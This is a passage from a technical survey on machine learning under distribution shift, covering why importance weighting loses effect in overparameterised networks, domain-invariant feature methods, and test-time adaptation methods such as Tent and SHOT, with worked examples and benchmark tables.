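where η is the step size. This is a sum of multiples of the training inputs. The weights change the multiples but not the inputs, so the parameters always equal their starting values plus some combination of training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits every label. It is the perfect fit closest to the starting point, which is the one with the smallest norm if training starts from zero. Researchers call this preference for one perfect fit over others the implicit bias of gradient descent.

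Weights do affect how fast the model fits the training data. In the example with two features, when training starts from zero with η = 0.05, the prediction for the first example after five steps is 0.41 if its weight is 1 and 0.92 if its weight is 4. After 50 steps, the prediction is within 0.01 of the label with either weight.

Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss or its multi-class version, cross-entropy, which never reaches zero. Once a linear model separates the classes, scaling up its parameters always lowers the loss. The parameters therefore grow without limit, and only their direction determines the predicted classes. Soudry and colleagues showed that, without weights, this direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting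 for deep learning*, proved that it approaches the same direction under any fixed positive weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2022), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain that giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and copies of a point do not change which boundary is farthest from the nearest points.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to disappear. Suppose there is one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1, and the model is a line with an intercept. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0. If the positive example has weight 256 and the negative example weight 1, training with very small steps on the exponential loss (which is close to the logistic loss for well-classified examples) puts the boundary at −0.47 at time 10, where time is the number of steps multiplied by the step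 size. The boundary is at −0.27 at time 1,000 and −0.16 at time 1,000,000. This matches the bound of Xu and colleagues, in which the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t, so halving the bound requires squaring the training time.

### Cats, dogs and 1,000 epochs

Work by Soudry and colleagues on linear models prompted the experiment that first raised the problem for deep networks. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256, trained for 1,000 passes through the data (epochs), and recorded the share of test images each network classified as dogs.

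Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. By the end it had no clear relation to them, even on photographs of other objects and on random noise. On average, 82% of the 17 models trained with different weights agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights from different random starting points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine networks, which removes some random variation. Still, changing the weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the random starting point.

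One objection is that a good classifier should ignore the weights anyway, because clear pictures of cats and dogs have only one right answer. To address this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels in each class. The network could still fit every label, and the weights still made little difference.

They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, however, the share of pairs classified as matching took over 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so such weights would still have an effect when training ends.

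L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory, because an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit and dropout doesn't. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also preserved some of the effect in a residual network, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why.

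### From class weights to input weights

Byrd and Lipton gave every cat one weight and every dog another, which is the correction for label shift. Under covariate shift, the weight depends on the input, so two cats can have different weights. The theory covers both cases because it allows each example its own weight, as long as every weight is positive. A training input that never occurs at test time has a density ratio of zero, which removes it from the data and can change the fitted model.

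Under label shift, a classifier that ignores the weights makes avoidable mistakes, because the right prediction for an ambiguous image changes with the class frequencies. Under covariate shift, the right prediction for each input stays the same, so a network that ignores the weights does worse only if weighting would have improved its predictions between or beyond the training examples. The share of images classified as dogs shows whether weighting changed the model, but not whether an unchanged model does badly on shifted inputs.

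Importance weighting still works for evaluating a network that fits its training data perfectly. The weighted training error is zero whatever the test distribution is, so it can't be used to estimate the test error. But the network does make mistakes on held-out examples, and weighting the errors on those examples gives an unbiased estimate of the test error.

### How much influence is left

Xu and colleagues argue that weights can still affect test error in a network that training has not taken to its limit. They prove a bound for covariate shift in which the test error is at most the sum of two main terms and a small remainder. The first is the weighted share of training examples with a margin below some value γ, where the margin measures how far the network's output is on the right side, after scaling its parameters to norm 1. The second is proportional to

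√( E_train( w(x)² ) ) / ( γ√n ).

The expectation is the mean squared weight, so the second term is the same as for a sample without a shift whose size is the effective sample size. If 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 18, this term is 7.4 times as large as it would be without the shift.

A higher γ reduces the second term but leaves more examples below the threshold. Xu and colleagues suggest that training with the density ratios pushes the boundary away from examples that are common at test time, so the examples left below γ have small weights. This is a reason to expect a lower error, but a lower upper bound does not guarantee one. Their experiment on this point also changes the class frequencies instead of the inputs.

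They also found that weights speed up training most when they are large on the examples nearest the maximum-margin boundary. Density ratios may not be large on those examples, since an input can be common at test time and easy to classify. If a linear model cannot separate all the data, the weights have a lasting effect on how it fits the part it cannot separate, as in the one-parameter example.

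Zhai and colleagues reach a more pessimistic result that covers many more methods. It applies to any procedure that minimises a weighted average loss, even if the weights change during training. This includes most versions of distributionally robust optimisation, which repeatedly gives more weight to the examples or groups the model currently handles worst. If the weights settle at positive values and the training steps are small enough, a linear model with more parameters than examples ends up with the same parameters as it would without weighting. For very wide networks trained with squared loss, the difference between the weighted and unweighted models' predictions at any test input shrinks towards zero as the width grows.

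The proof for networks assumes a very wide network, which changes so little during training that a linear model approximates it throughout. The internal features of ordinary networks change much more, and Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not apply to them. The approximation also fails for unregularised logistic loss, because the parameters grow without limit, so Zhai and colleagues prove the result for that loss only in linear models. For a broader class of networks, Xu and colleagues show that the margin approaches its maximum as an L2 penalty shrinks to zero, however the training examples are weighted. Neither result covers networks whose training is stopped early.

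### Changing the loss function

Wang and colleagues attribute the fading effect of weights to the shape of the loss function rather than the number of parameters. For a well-classified example with margin m, a model with parameters of size R has a logistic loss of about exp(−Rm). Multiplying this loss by a weight w is the same as subtracting log(w) from Rm. Because log(w) stays fixed as R grows, the weight matters less and less, and even a weight of 256 subtracts only about 5.5. They propose a loss that falls as a power of the margin, such as 1/(Rm). The weighted loss is then w/(Rm), and increasing R shrinks every example's loss by the same factor, so the weights keep their relative influence.

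In the example with points at 1 and −1, training with this loss eventually puts the boundary at −0.73. The positive example's margin is then about 6.3 times the negative example's, and 6.3 is approximately the cube root of the weight ratio, 256.

Wang and colleagues' theory calls for weights close to the cube of the usual ratio, because an example's margin grows roughly as the cube root of its weight. They study two classes with many more input dimensions than examples, where different training examples are nearly at right angles to each other. The fitted direction is a sum of training examples, each counted roughly in proportion to its margin. If one class has ten times as many examples as the other, each minority example needs ten times the margin to balance the sum, which takes a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10. With such weights and sufficiently distinct classes, the test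 error approaches zero in large problems. In the same setting, the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8 if the imbalance is severe.

Weighted polynomial loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to nine percentage points on two tasks, using networks trained past the point of fitting every label. One task was telling cats from dogs, with ten times as many cats in training. The other was classifying hair colour in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with a different mix of men and women in training and test. Raising the weights to a higher power helped further, but training was stable only up to a power of 1.5 on the first task and 2 on the second. A rival loss that adjusts the network's outputs by class did about two points better on cats and dogs after extensive tuning.

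None of this theory covers how to transform density ratios under covariate shift. In the earlier example, the weights for the young and the old, 0.25 and 4, differ by a factor of 16. Cubing them would raise that factor to 4,096, and the weighted loss would no longer estimate the test risk.

### Early stopping, regularisation and subsampling

Weighting can still help if training stops early, because it changes how quickly the network learns each class. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 examples in each of two classes and 10 in each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common classes apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had improved on all four by about step 70. In a simplified, exactly solvable model, weighting by the inverse square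 root of class frequency made the model learn all the distinctions at nearly the same speed, but training still ended at the same solution as without weights.

Longer training can cancel the benefit of weighting and even make it harmful. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that accuracy on the worst-served group collapsed over long runs when pretrained models were fine-tuned with class weights on CelebA and on a set of online comments. The paper attributes this to overfitting a few heavily weighted examples.

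Regularisation limits how closely the model fits the data, so its strength determines how much the weights affect the predictions. In the two-feature example, adding a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² to half the weighted squared error changes the prediction for the first example from 1 to 2w₁/(2w₁ + μ). With μ = 0.01, the prediction is above 0.99 for a weight of either 1 or 4. With μ = 1, it is 0.67 for a weight of 1 and 0.89 for a weight of 4, but neither model fits the label. Zhai and colleagues prove a more general result for wide networks with squared loss. If the regularised network's training error is below ε, its predictions differ from those of an unweighted, unregularised network by at most order √ε.

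Both remedies therefore make the effective correction depend on a setting unrelated to the shift, either the stopping time or the penalty. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose that setting so that the weights have their intended effect. One practical way is importance-weighted validation, which compares the resulting models directly. Wang and colleagues chose their stopping points by weighted validation accuracy, and early stopping improved results with both loss functions. However, Zhai and colleagues point to two large benchmark studies in which weighting methods gained little over ordinary training on realistic shifts, even with early stopping.

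Subsampling discards examples, which changes the set of points the network has to fit. It clearly changed the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks, whereas class weights did not. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that subsampling also performed well on four common benchmarks that score a model by its accuracy on the group where it does worst.

For covariate shift, the learner can keep each training example with probability w(x)/M, where M is the largest weight. The remaining examples follow the test distribution. In the sample of 800 young and 200 old people, this keeps all the old people and about 50 of the young, for a total of about 250, compared with an effective sample size of 308 under weighting. If one weight is very large, almost no examples are kept. Subsampling also adds no new old people, so it can help only if fitting the 750 discarded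 young people made the network worse on the test population.

### Retraining the last layer and other recent tests

With a pretrained network, there is another way to make weights count. The learner can keep all its layers fixed except the last, which is a linear model with far fewer parameters and often cannot fit every label. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights work again in this setting but need to be larger than usual. If a share π of examples belongs to the rarer class, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the weight that equalises the two classes' errors under squared loss is

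(1 − π)/π + ( (1 − π)/π − 1 ) × δ/(2π − δ).

With π = 0.2 and five examples per feature, the formula raises the usual weight of 4 to 7. With 2.5 examples per feature or fewer, no weight equalises the errors. The formula assumes normally distributed features, but it gave better weights than the usual ratio when Stromberg and colleagues retrained the last layer of an image network on only 20 examples. In their theory, weighting also works better than subsampling, because the model cannot fit all the data and discarding some leaves fewer examples per feature.

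That work also concerns class frequencies, and few studies, even in 2025 and 2026, directly test input weights in neural networks. Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, combined cats and dogs into one class and cars and trucks into another, then changed the mix within each class between training and test. Weighting brought no gain, but every network scored about 50%, even one trained without shift. Byrd and Lipton's networks reached 80–85% on the harder task of telling cats from dogs, so Vo's result probably reflects a problem with the experiment and is not evidence against weighting.

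Jiao and colleagues ran more informative experiments, in which they trained predictors on fixed learned features for 200 epochs. Weights estimated from the original inputs gave higher accuracy than no weights on three of six data sets, lower accuracy on one and the same on two. Weights estimated from the features did best on all six, and gained 11 points over no weights on a small set of blood donation records. Weights can therefore still matter in a network after fairly long training. But the final predictor used only a few features and may not have been able to fit every label, in which case the theory does not imply that the weights' effect would vanish.

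There is even less evidence on large pretrained models. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) studies models that learn a new task from examples in their input. Reweighting the pretraining tasks to spread them more evenly gave small gains on linear regression under large shifts, and almost none in one of two tests on random processes.

Developers of large language models routinely weight both individual samples and whole domains of text, as *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) describes. These models are usually trained on most of their text only a few times and do not fit it exactly, so the weights can have a lasting effect. But developers commonly set domain weights by trying different mixtures on small models and using the best one for a large model, which involves no density ratio.

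## Adapting a network with unlabelled test data

Weighting the training examples often has little lasting effect on a network that fits every training label, but a learner can also use unlabelled test inputs to change the network itself. Some methods train the network on the training data and the test inputs together, so that its internal features have the same distribution in training and at test time. Others adjust a trained network while it is in use, an approach called test-time adaptation.

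### Features with the same distribution in both samples

Let R(x) again be the list of learned features from which a network predicts the label. Suppose a network learns to find tumours in microscope slides from one hospital, and a second hospital stains its slides a deeper pink. If a feature in R(x) measures pinkness, its values will differ between the hospitals, and predictions that rely on it may be wrong at the second. Domain-invariant methods train the network to learn features with the same distribution at both hospitals, such as the size of the cell nuclei.

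Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested two classic methods of this kind. Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) add a second classifier, which tries to tell from R(x) whether an input belongs to the training or the test sample. In each training step this classifier reduces its own loss D, while the feature layers reduce

(loss on the labelled training examples) − μD,

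where μ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The feature layers therefore learn to predict the labels while making the two samples hard to tell apart. Correlation alignment (CORAL) needs no second classifier. It penalises differences between the means and covariances of the features in the two samples, so other differences in the shape of the distributions can remain.

Matching the distributions is the wrong goal if the class frequencies have changed. Suppose half of the training slides show tumours but only 10% of the test slides do. If R(x) has the same distribution in both samples, any classifier that uses R(x) flags the same share q of slides in both. Its error rate is at least |q − 0.5| in training and at least |q − 0.1| at test time, so the two error rates add up to at least 40%. The penalty would discourage features that identified every tumour, because their distributions would differ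 between the two samples.

### Ben-David's bound on test error

The usual argument for invariant features comes from a bound that Shai Ben-David and coauthors published in 2010. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present it for a class H of classifiers that assign one of two labels. Apart from a term for sampling error, every classifier h in H satisfies

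R_test(h) ≤ R_train(h) + ½d + λ.

R_train(h) is the error rate on the training distribution. The term ½d is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. It depends only on the inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training and test error that any single classifier in H can reach.

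To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that reaches λ, so λ = R_train(h*) + R_test(h*). On a test input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree, so R_test(h) is at most R_test(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on test inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most ½d. On a training input, they can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R_train(h) + R_train(h*). Combining these inequalities gives R_test(h) ≤ R_train(h) + ½d + λ.

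A learner can estimate ½d without labels by training a classifier to separate the two samples. Each classifier allowed for this task marks the inputs on which some two classifiers in H disagree. If the samples are equally large and the best allowed classifier is right on a fraction a of the inputs, ½d is 2a − 1. For example, suppose H contains every classifier that splits the line at a threshold, and the samples come from the earlier pairs of normal distributions with variance 1. When the means are 0.5 apart, the best allowed classifier is 60% accurate, so ½d is about 0.2. When they are 3 apart, it is 93% accurate, so ½d is about 0.87.

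A richer class H tends to have a larger d because it contains more pairs of classifiers, but it can also have a smaller λ. The bound's numerical value is rarely useful. For example, linear classifiers with ten inputs have a VC dimension (a measure of a class's flexibility) of 11, which makes the sampling term 0.60 at 95% confidence, even with 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each distribution.

Nobody can estimate λ without test labels. Redko and colleagues also describe a version of the bound for learners who have a few, which they can use to decide how much weight to give labelled training and test examples. For example, if the VC dimension is 11 and ½d, λ and the sampling term add up to 0.3, a learner with at least about 120 labelled test examples minimises the bound by ignoring the training data entirely.

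### When matching the features is not enough

The bound guarantees a low test error if the training error, ½d and λ are all small. In a second paper from 2010, which Redko and colleagues list among several impossibility results, Ben-David and coauthors proved that assuming covariate shift cannot replace either of the last two conditions. Two small examples show why.

Let H again contain the classifiers that split the line at a threshold. Suppose the training inputs are the even numbers from 0 to 98, all with label 0, and the test inputs are the odd numbers from 1 to 99. Every interval contains nearly equal shares of the two samples, so ½d is only 0.02. But the test labels could all be 0 or all be 1. Covariate shift holds in either case, because no input occurs in both samples. The learner also has the same data in either case, so its test error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, whatever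 it predicts. When all the test labels are 1, λ is 0.98.

The second example, in which λ is zero but the inputs are far apart, is the problem of missing overlap from an earlier section. For instance, the training inputs might lie between 0 and 1 and all have label 0, while the test inputs lie between 2 and 3 and all share one label. Some threshold classifier labels both samples correctly, but the available data do not determine which label the test inputs share.

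Feature matching can create such a problem where a good classifier existed before. Han Zhao and coauthors gave a one-dimensional example in 2019. The training inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and the test inputs are uniform between 1 and 2. The label is 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 elsewhere, so one rule is right for both samples. Suppose the network learns the feature

R(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and R(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

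The feature is then uniform between 0 and 1 in both samples, so its two distributions match exactly. In training, the label is 1 when R(x) is above 0.5, and a classifier with this threshold makes no training errors. At test time, the label is 1 when R(x) is below 0.5, so the same classifier is wrong on every test input.

Ben-David's bound still holds here. For classifiers that use R(x), its training error and ½d terms are both 0, and λ is 1. Methods such as DANN and CORAL reduce the first two terms, but their objectives don't keep λ small. If the network had used R(x) = 2 − x for positive inputs, the match would also have been perfect, and every test prediction would have been right. The learner needs test labels or a further assumption to choose between the two representations.

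### Results on WILDS 2.0

In 2021, Sagawa and colleagues tested how well such methods work on realistic shifts. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight data sets, including tumour slides from several hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras. The table shows test scores on the six data sets where they ran both CORAL and DANN. Higher scores are better, and a dash means they did not run the method.

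| Data set and score | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour slides, accuracy (%) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from satellites, accuracy in the worst region (%) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Wildlife cameras, macro F1 (%) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from satellites, correlation | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
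| Activity of molecules, average precision (%) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 27.5 | – |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer (%) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | – | – |

CORAL and DANN scored below ordinary training on all six data sets, although some of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. The only clear gains came from Noisy Student and SwAV, on two image data sets. Noisy Student uses one network's predictions to label the unlabelled inputs, then trains a second network on them. SwAV first trains a network on unlabelled images to assign altered copies of the same image to the same cluster.

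Both of these methods depend on good ways of altering images. Ordinary training also benefited from random changes to the images, including colour shifts that resemble differences in staining. Its accuracy on tumour slides was 82.0% with these changes and 70.8% without them. True labels helped much more than unlabelled images did. When Sagawa and colleagues trained with the true labels of the extra satellite images, the land-use score rose from 34.8% to 58.7%.

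Faulty code probably doesn't explain the poor results, because the same implementations, except for CORAL, beat ordinary training on a standard test of the time, adapting from photographs to sketches. The results are now five years old, and much of the later work instead adapts a pretrained network while it is in use.

### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

Test-time adaptation usually needs neither labels nor the original training data. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classes it as a form of test-time learning, in which a system changes its own state during use, and contrasts this with spending more computation on each answer. For many image networks, the simplest method is to recompute the statistics in the batch-normalisation layers. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) traces this step in detail.

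A batch-normalisation layer replaces each activation a (the output of one unit in the network) with

γ(a − m)/s + β,

where m is a mean, s is a standard deviation, and γ and β are learned parameters. During training, m and s come from the current batch of examples. In ordinary use, the network takes averages saved from training. An adapted network computes m and s from the current batch of test inputs instead.

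Suppose one unit has an activation of 7 or 9 for cats and 11 or 13 for dogs, with all four values equally common. The training mean is 10, and the network classifies an image as a dog when the normalised activation is positive. Brighter test images add 8 to every activation, so cats now give 15 or 17 and dogs 19 or 21. With the saved mean of 10, the network classifies every image as a dog. With a new mean of 18 from a balanced test batch, the normalised activations are the same as in training and the network classifies every image correctly. Recomputing the mean and variance would also correct for a change that multiplied every activation by a positive constant.

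In a convolutional network, adding the same amount to every pixel adds a constant to each unit in the first layer, except near the edges of the image. Recomputing that layer's normalization statistics on the test data can therefore remove the change before it reaches later layers. Blur is harder to correct because it removes detail that rescaling activations cannot restore. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) reports results on ImageNet-C, which contains photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, at the highest severity. Recomputing the statistics raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network from 59.1% to 65.3% on brightened photographs and from 5.4% to 16.9% on photographs with altered contrast, but lowered it from 17.9% to 15.1% on out-of-focus photographs.

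The method also fails if the classes in a batch are unbalanced. More dogs can raise the average activation just as brighter images can, but the method always corrects for brightness. If a bright batch contains only dogs, the new mean is 20, so the network classifies every dog with an activation of 19 as a cat and gets half the batch wrong. In this example, errors begin once dogs make up more than three quarters of the batch. The same happens when brightness hasn't changed, so adaptation can cause errors in a network that was making none.

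With a batch of one image, the mean equals the activation itself, so every normalised activation is 0. Convolutional layers are affected less because they also average over positions in the image, but their statistics are still poor estimates. Batches that mix different kinds of images can also cause errors. If half of the images are bright and half are not, the mean activation is 14. The network then classifies every bright image as a dog and every other image as a cat, so half of its predictions are wrong.

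### Entropy minimisation

Tent, which Dequan Wang and coauthors proposed in 2021, adds a learning step to the new statistics. For each batch, it computes the network's predicted probabilities p_c for the classes c and their entropy,

−Σ p_c log p_c,

which is high when the network is unsure. With two classes, the entropy is 0.69 for probabilities of 50% and 50%, 0.33 for 90% and 10%, and 0.06 for 99% and 1%. Tent then changes γ and β in every normalisation layer by a small gradient step that lowers the average entropy, and moves on to the next batch. The rest of the network stays fixed.

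The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than unsure ones. If the classes form separate clusters, lowering the entropy tends to move the decision boundary into the gap between them. But the entropy also reaches its minimum when the network gives the same answer to every input with complete certainty.

A one-parameter example shows how a network can end up assigning every image to the same class. Suppose it gives each dog a score of z and each cat a score of −z, and the predicted probability of a dog is 1/(1 + exp(−score − b)). Adaptation can change only b, which starts near 0, and the batch has equal numbers of dogs and cats. If z = 3, the network classifies every image correctly with about 95% confidence, and gradient steps bring a small error in b back to 0. If z = 1, the classifications are still correct, but confidence is only 73%. A slightly positive b then makes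 predictions a little more confident for dogs and a little less confident for cats, and each step increases b further until the network classifies every image as a dog. Small errors in b grow like this when the initial confidence is below about 82%.

Niu and colleagues observed a similar pattern in real networks. Entropy minimisation on a ResNet-50 was stable under moderate noise, but under severe noise the network came to predict the same class for nearly all images. The gradient first grew sharply and then fell almost to zero, as in the one-parameter example. When more parameters were adjustable, they also found warning signs inside the network, including features that became highly correlated with one another.

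### Test-time training

Test-time training, an earlier method by Yu Sun and coauthors, gives the network a second task whose answers are known without human labels. In the original version, the network has to recognise by how much somebody has rotated an image. The procedure has three stages:

1. During training, the network learns to predict both the label and the rotation. The two tasks share the early layers and have separate later layers.
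2. When a test image arrives, the system rotates it by known angles and updates the shared layers to reduce the error on the rotation task.
3. The updated shared layers and the original label layers then predict the label.

The update helps only if making the layers better at recognising rotation also makes them better at recognising the object. Rotation would be a poor choice for microscope slides, which have no natural upright position. Later versions use other tasks, such as reconstructing hidden parts of the image.

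The main drawbacks of test-time training are that it requires a specially trained network and much more computation. Niu and colleagues found that it took 3,600 seconds for 50,000 images, compared with 110 for Tent. However, it was generally more stable than Tent when they varied the batch size and the order of the classes, although its results with a vision transformer varied a lot with the order of the images.

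### Small, unbalanced and mixed batches

Tent does well under favourable conditions. Sreeram and colleagues found that it raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C from 18% to 43% with shuffled batches of 64 images and one kind of damage at a time. Niu and colleagues tested it under less favourable conditions, again at the highest severity. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

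| Network | Method | Images sorted by class | One image at a time | All 15 kinds of damage mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | None | 18.0 | 18.0 | – |
| | Tent | 2.1 | 0.1 | – |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | None | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| | SAR² | 51.7 | 53.8 | 43.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalisation | None | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
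| | Tent | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| | SAR² | 64.6 | 67.4 | 61.2 |

ImageNet-C has 1,000 classes, so random guessing would give 0.1% accuracy. Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics separately for each image, so they do not depend on the other images in the batch. This removes one cause of failure, but entropy minimisation can still collapse.

SAR², proposed by Niu and colleagues, skips images whose predictions have high entropy and searches for parameter values at which small changes have little effect on the entropy. It also keeps a running average of the features for each class. If the network is unbiased, the mean of these averages should not resemble any particular class, so SAR² penalises confident predictions for that mean. This counteracts a drift towards predicting a single class.

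Mixed damage is difficult because different kinds need different corrections. In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) adapted a network separately to each of the 15 kinds of damage in ImageNet-C and compared the directions in which its parameters moved. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.69, and for one kind it was sometimes close to 0. They also cite a strong earlier method whose accuracy fell from 71.3% to 65.9% when the kinds were mixed. Their method keeps several sets of normalisation parameters and learns which set to use for each image.

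### Natural shifts

Artificial damage changes an image but not its correct label, whereas differences between real data sets may not be confined to the images. In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation for Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained large vision transformers to recognise seven expressions in three collections of photographs (AffectNet, RAF-DB and FERPlus) and applied eight adaptation methods. The table summarises the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, across the six ways to train on one collection and test on another.

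| Method | Largest gain | Largest loss | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3A | +7.5 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Tent | +2.7 | −2.1 | +0.2 |
| EATA | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| SHOT | +11.3 | −14.3 | −2.0 |
| CoTTA | none | −7.3 | −4.0 |

SHOT produced the largest gain in the study, 11.34 points, raising accuracy from 41.83% to 53.17% for a network trained on FERPlus and tested on AffectNet. But when a network trained on the same FERPlus photographs was tested on RAF-DB, SHOT lowered accuracy by 13.91 points. It did even more harm when the network was both trained and tested on RAF-DB, with no shift to correct, lowering accuracy from 92.87% to 69.72%.

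SHOT keeps the last layer fixed and changes the feature layers. It makes each prediction more confident while spreading the predictions over all classes, and it also trains on labels that the network assigns. Turnbull and colleagues conclude that SHOT helps when the test photographs are noisy and hard to classify, as in AffectNet. Spreading the predictions may also matter, because it suits a test set with balanced classes and does harm when a few expressions dominate. T3A leaves the features alone and only adjusts a typical feature vector for each class, using confident test predictions. EATA, which updates the network only on reliable and varied images, made almost no difference.

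These collections also differ in how people labelled them. In AffectNet, two annotators agreed on only 60.7% of the images in a sample. Some of the drop in accuracy between collections may therefore come from different labelling rules, which matching the inputs cannot correct.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, compared more than 20 methods on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. The best method depended on the type of shift, as these average accuracies (in per cent) show.

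| Method | Other versions of ImageNet | Specialised subjects | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 57.2 | 63.8 | 25.5 |
| TPS | 63.0 | 65.2 | 27.4 |
| OnZeta | 59.9 | 69.4 | 29.4 |
| DeYO | 57.9 | 64.3 | 35.0 |

The first column covers sketches, artworks and other unusual pictures of familiar objects. TPS does best on these by slightly shifting the numerical representation of each class description. The second covers subjects such as aircraft models and satellite images, which may be very different from what CLIP learned in training. OnZeta does best on these by collecting information about the classes from the whole stream of test images. DeYO adjusts normalisation layers, as Tent does, but selects its images more carefully. It works best on damaged images, where the damage changes the basic statistics of the activations.

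Huang and colleagues also found that much of the benefit comes from extra views of each image rather than from changing parameters. TPT makes many cropped or altered copies of an image, keeps those with confident predictions, and adjusts the text prompt to lower their entropy. It averaged 59.9% on the first type of shift. ZERO takes a vote over similar copies without changing the model, and averaged 60.9%.

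TPT normally resets its parameters after every image. When Huang and colleagues let the changes accumulate, accuracy fell below 10% within a few thousand images and ended near 3%. Updates based on early mistakes stayed in the parameters and led to more mistakes.

### Time limits

Most studies let a method finish adapting to one batch before the next arrives. Sreeram and colleagues tested nine methods under various time limits, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. In one test, new batches arrived about as fast as the unadapted network could process them. The test counted a batch as wrong if it arrived and was replaced by the next one while the method was still processing an earlier batch.

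| Method | Batches processed | Accuracy on those batches | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| New batch statistics | 97% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 41% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| CMF | 25% | 46.0% | 11.5% |

With unlimited time, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 kinds of damage, but it came first in only 29 of 240 tests with time limits. Methods that learn by gradient steps took 2.4 to 4.9 times as long per batch as the unadapted network, while using new batch statistics added only about 3% to its time. When there was enough spare time between batches, the ranking was nearly the same as without limits.

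### Choosing settings without labels

Users of adaptation methods must choose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and number of steps without test labels. For CLIP, Huang and colleagues found that the best and worst learning rates they tried differed by 5.3 points of accuracy for TPT and 7.1 for TPS. The methods' average gains on other versions of ImageNet were smaller, at 2.7 and 5.8 points. A researcher who picks the learning rate by test accuracy can therefore report a gain that a user would not get.

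Studies choose training settings in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues chose them using labelled examples from a third distribution, which differed from both the training and the test distribution. This avoids using test labels but requires labels from at least one shifted population, which many users lack. Even with this help, most methods failed to beat ordinary training. Turnbull and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size for all eight methods. This is fair in one sense, but if those settings suited SHOT badly, they may explain part of its large losses. Sreeram and colleagues used each method's default settings and a single random seed.

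Settings can be compared by entropy without labels, and Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.93 between the entropy and accuracy of batches. But choosing the settings with the lowest entropy could select the worst ones, because a collapsed network has almost no entropy. Importance-weighted validation does not work for damaged photographs, because images like them never occur in training, so there are no labelled examples to weight.

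Users may also not notice when adaptation fails. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that needs labelled examples from the training distribution but none from the test distribution. It counts the predictions whose confidence is below a threshold. Suppose 40% of test predictions are below it, and 6% of predictions on the labelled examples were below it but correct. The error rate at test time is then at least about 34%, and the alarm goes off if this figure, minus a margin for sampling error, is too far above the original error rate.

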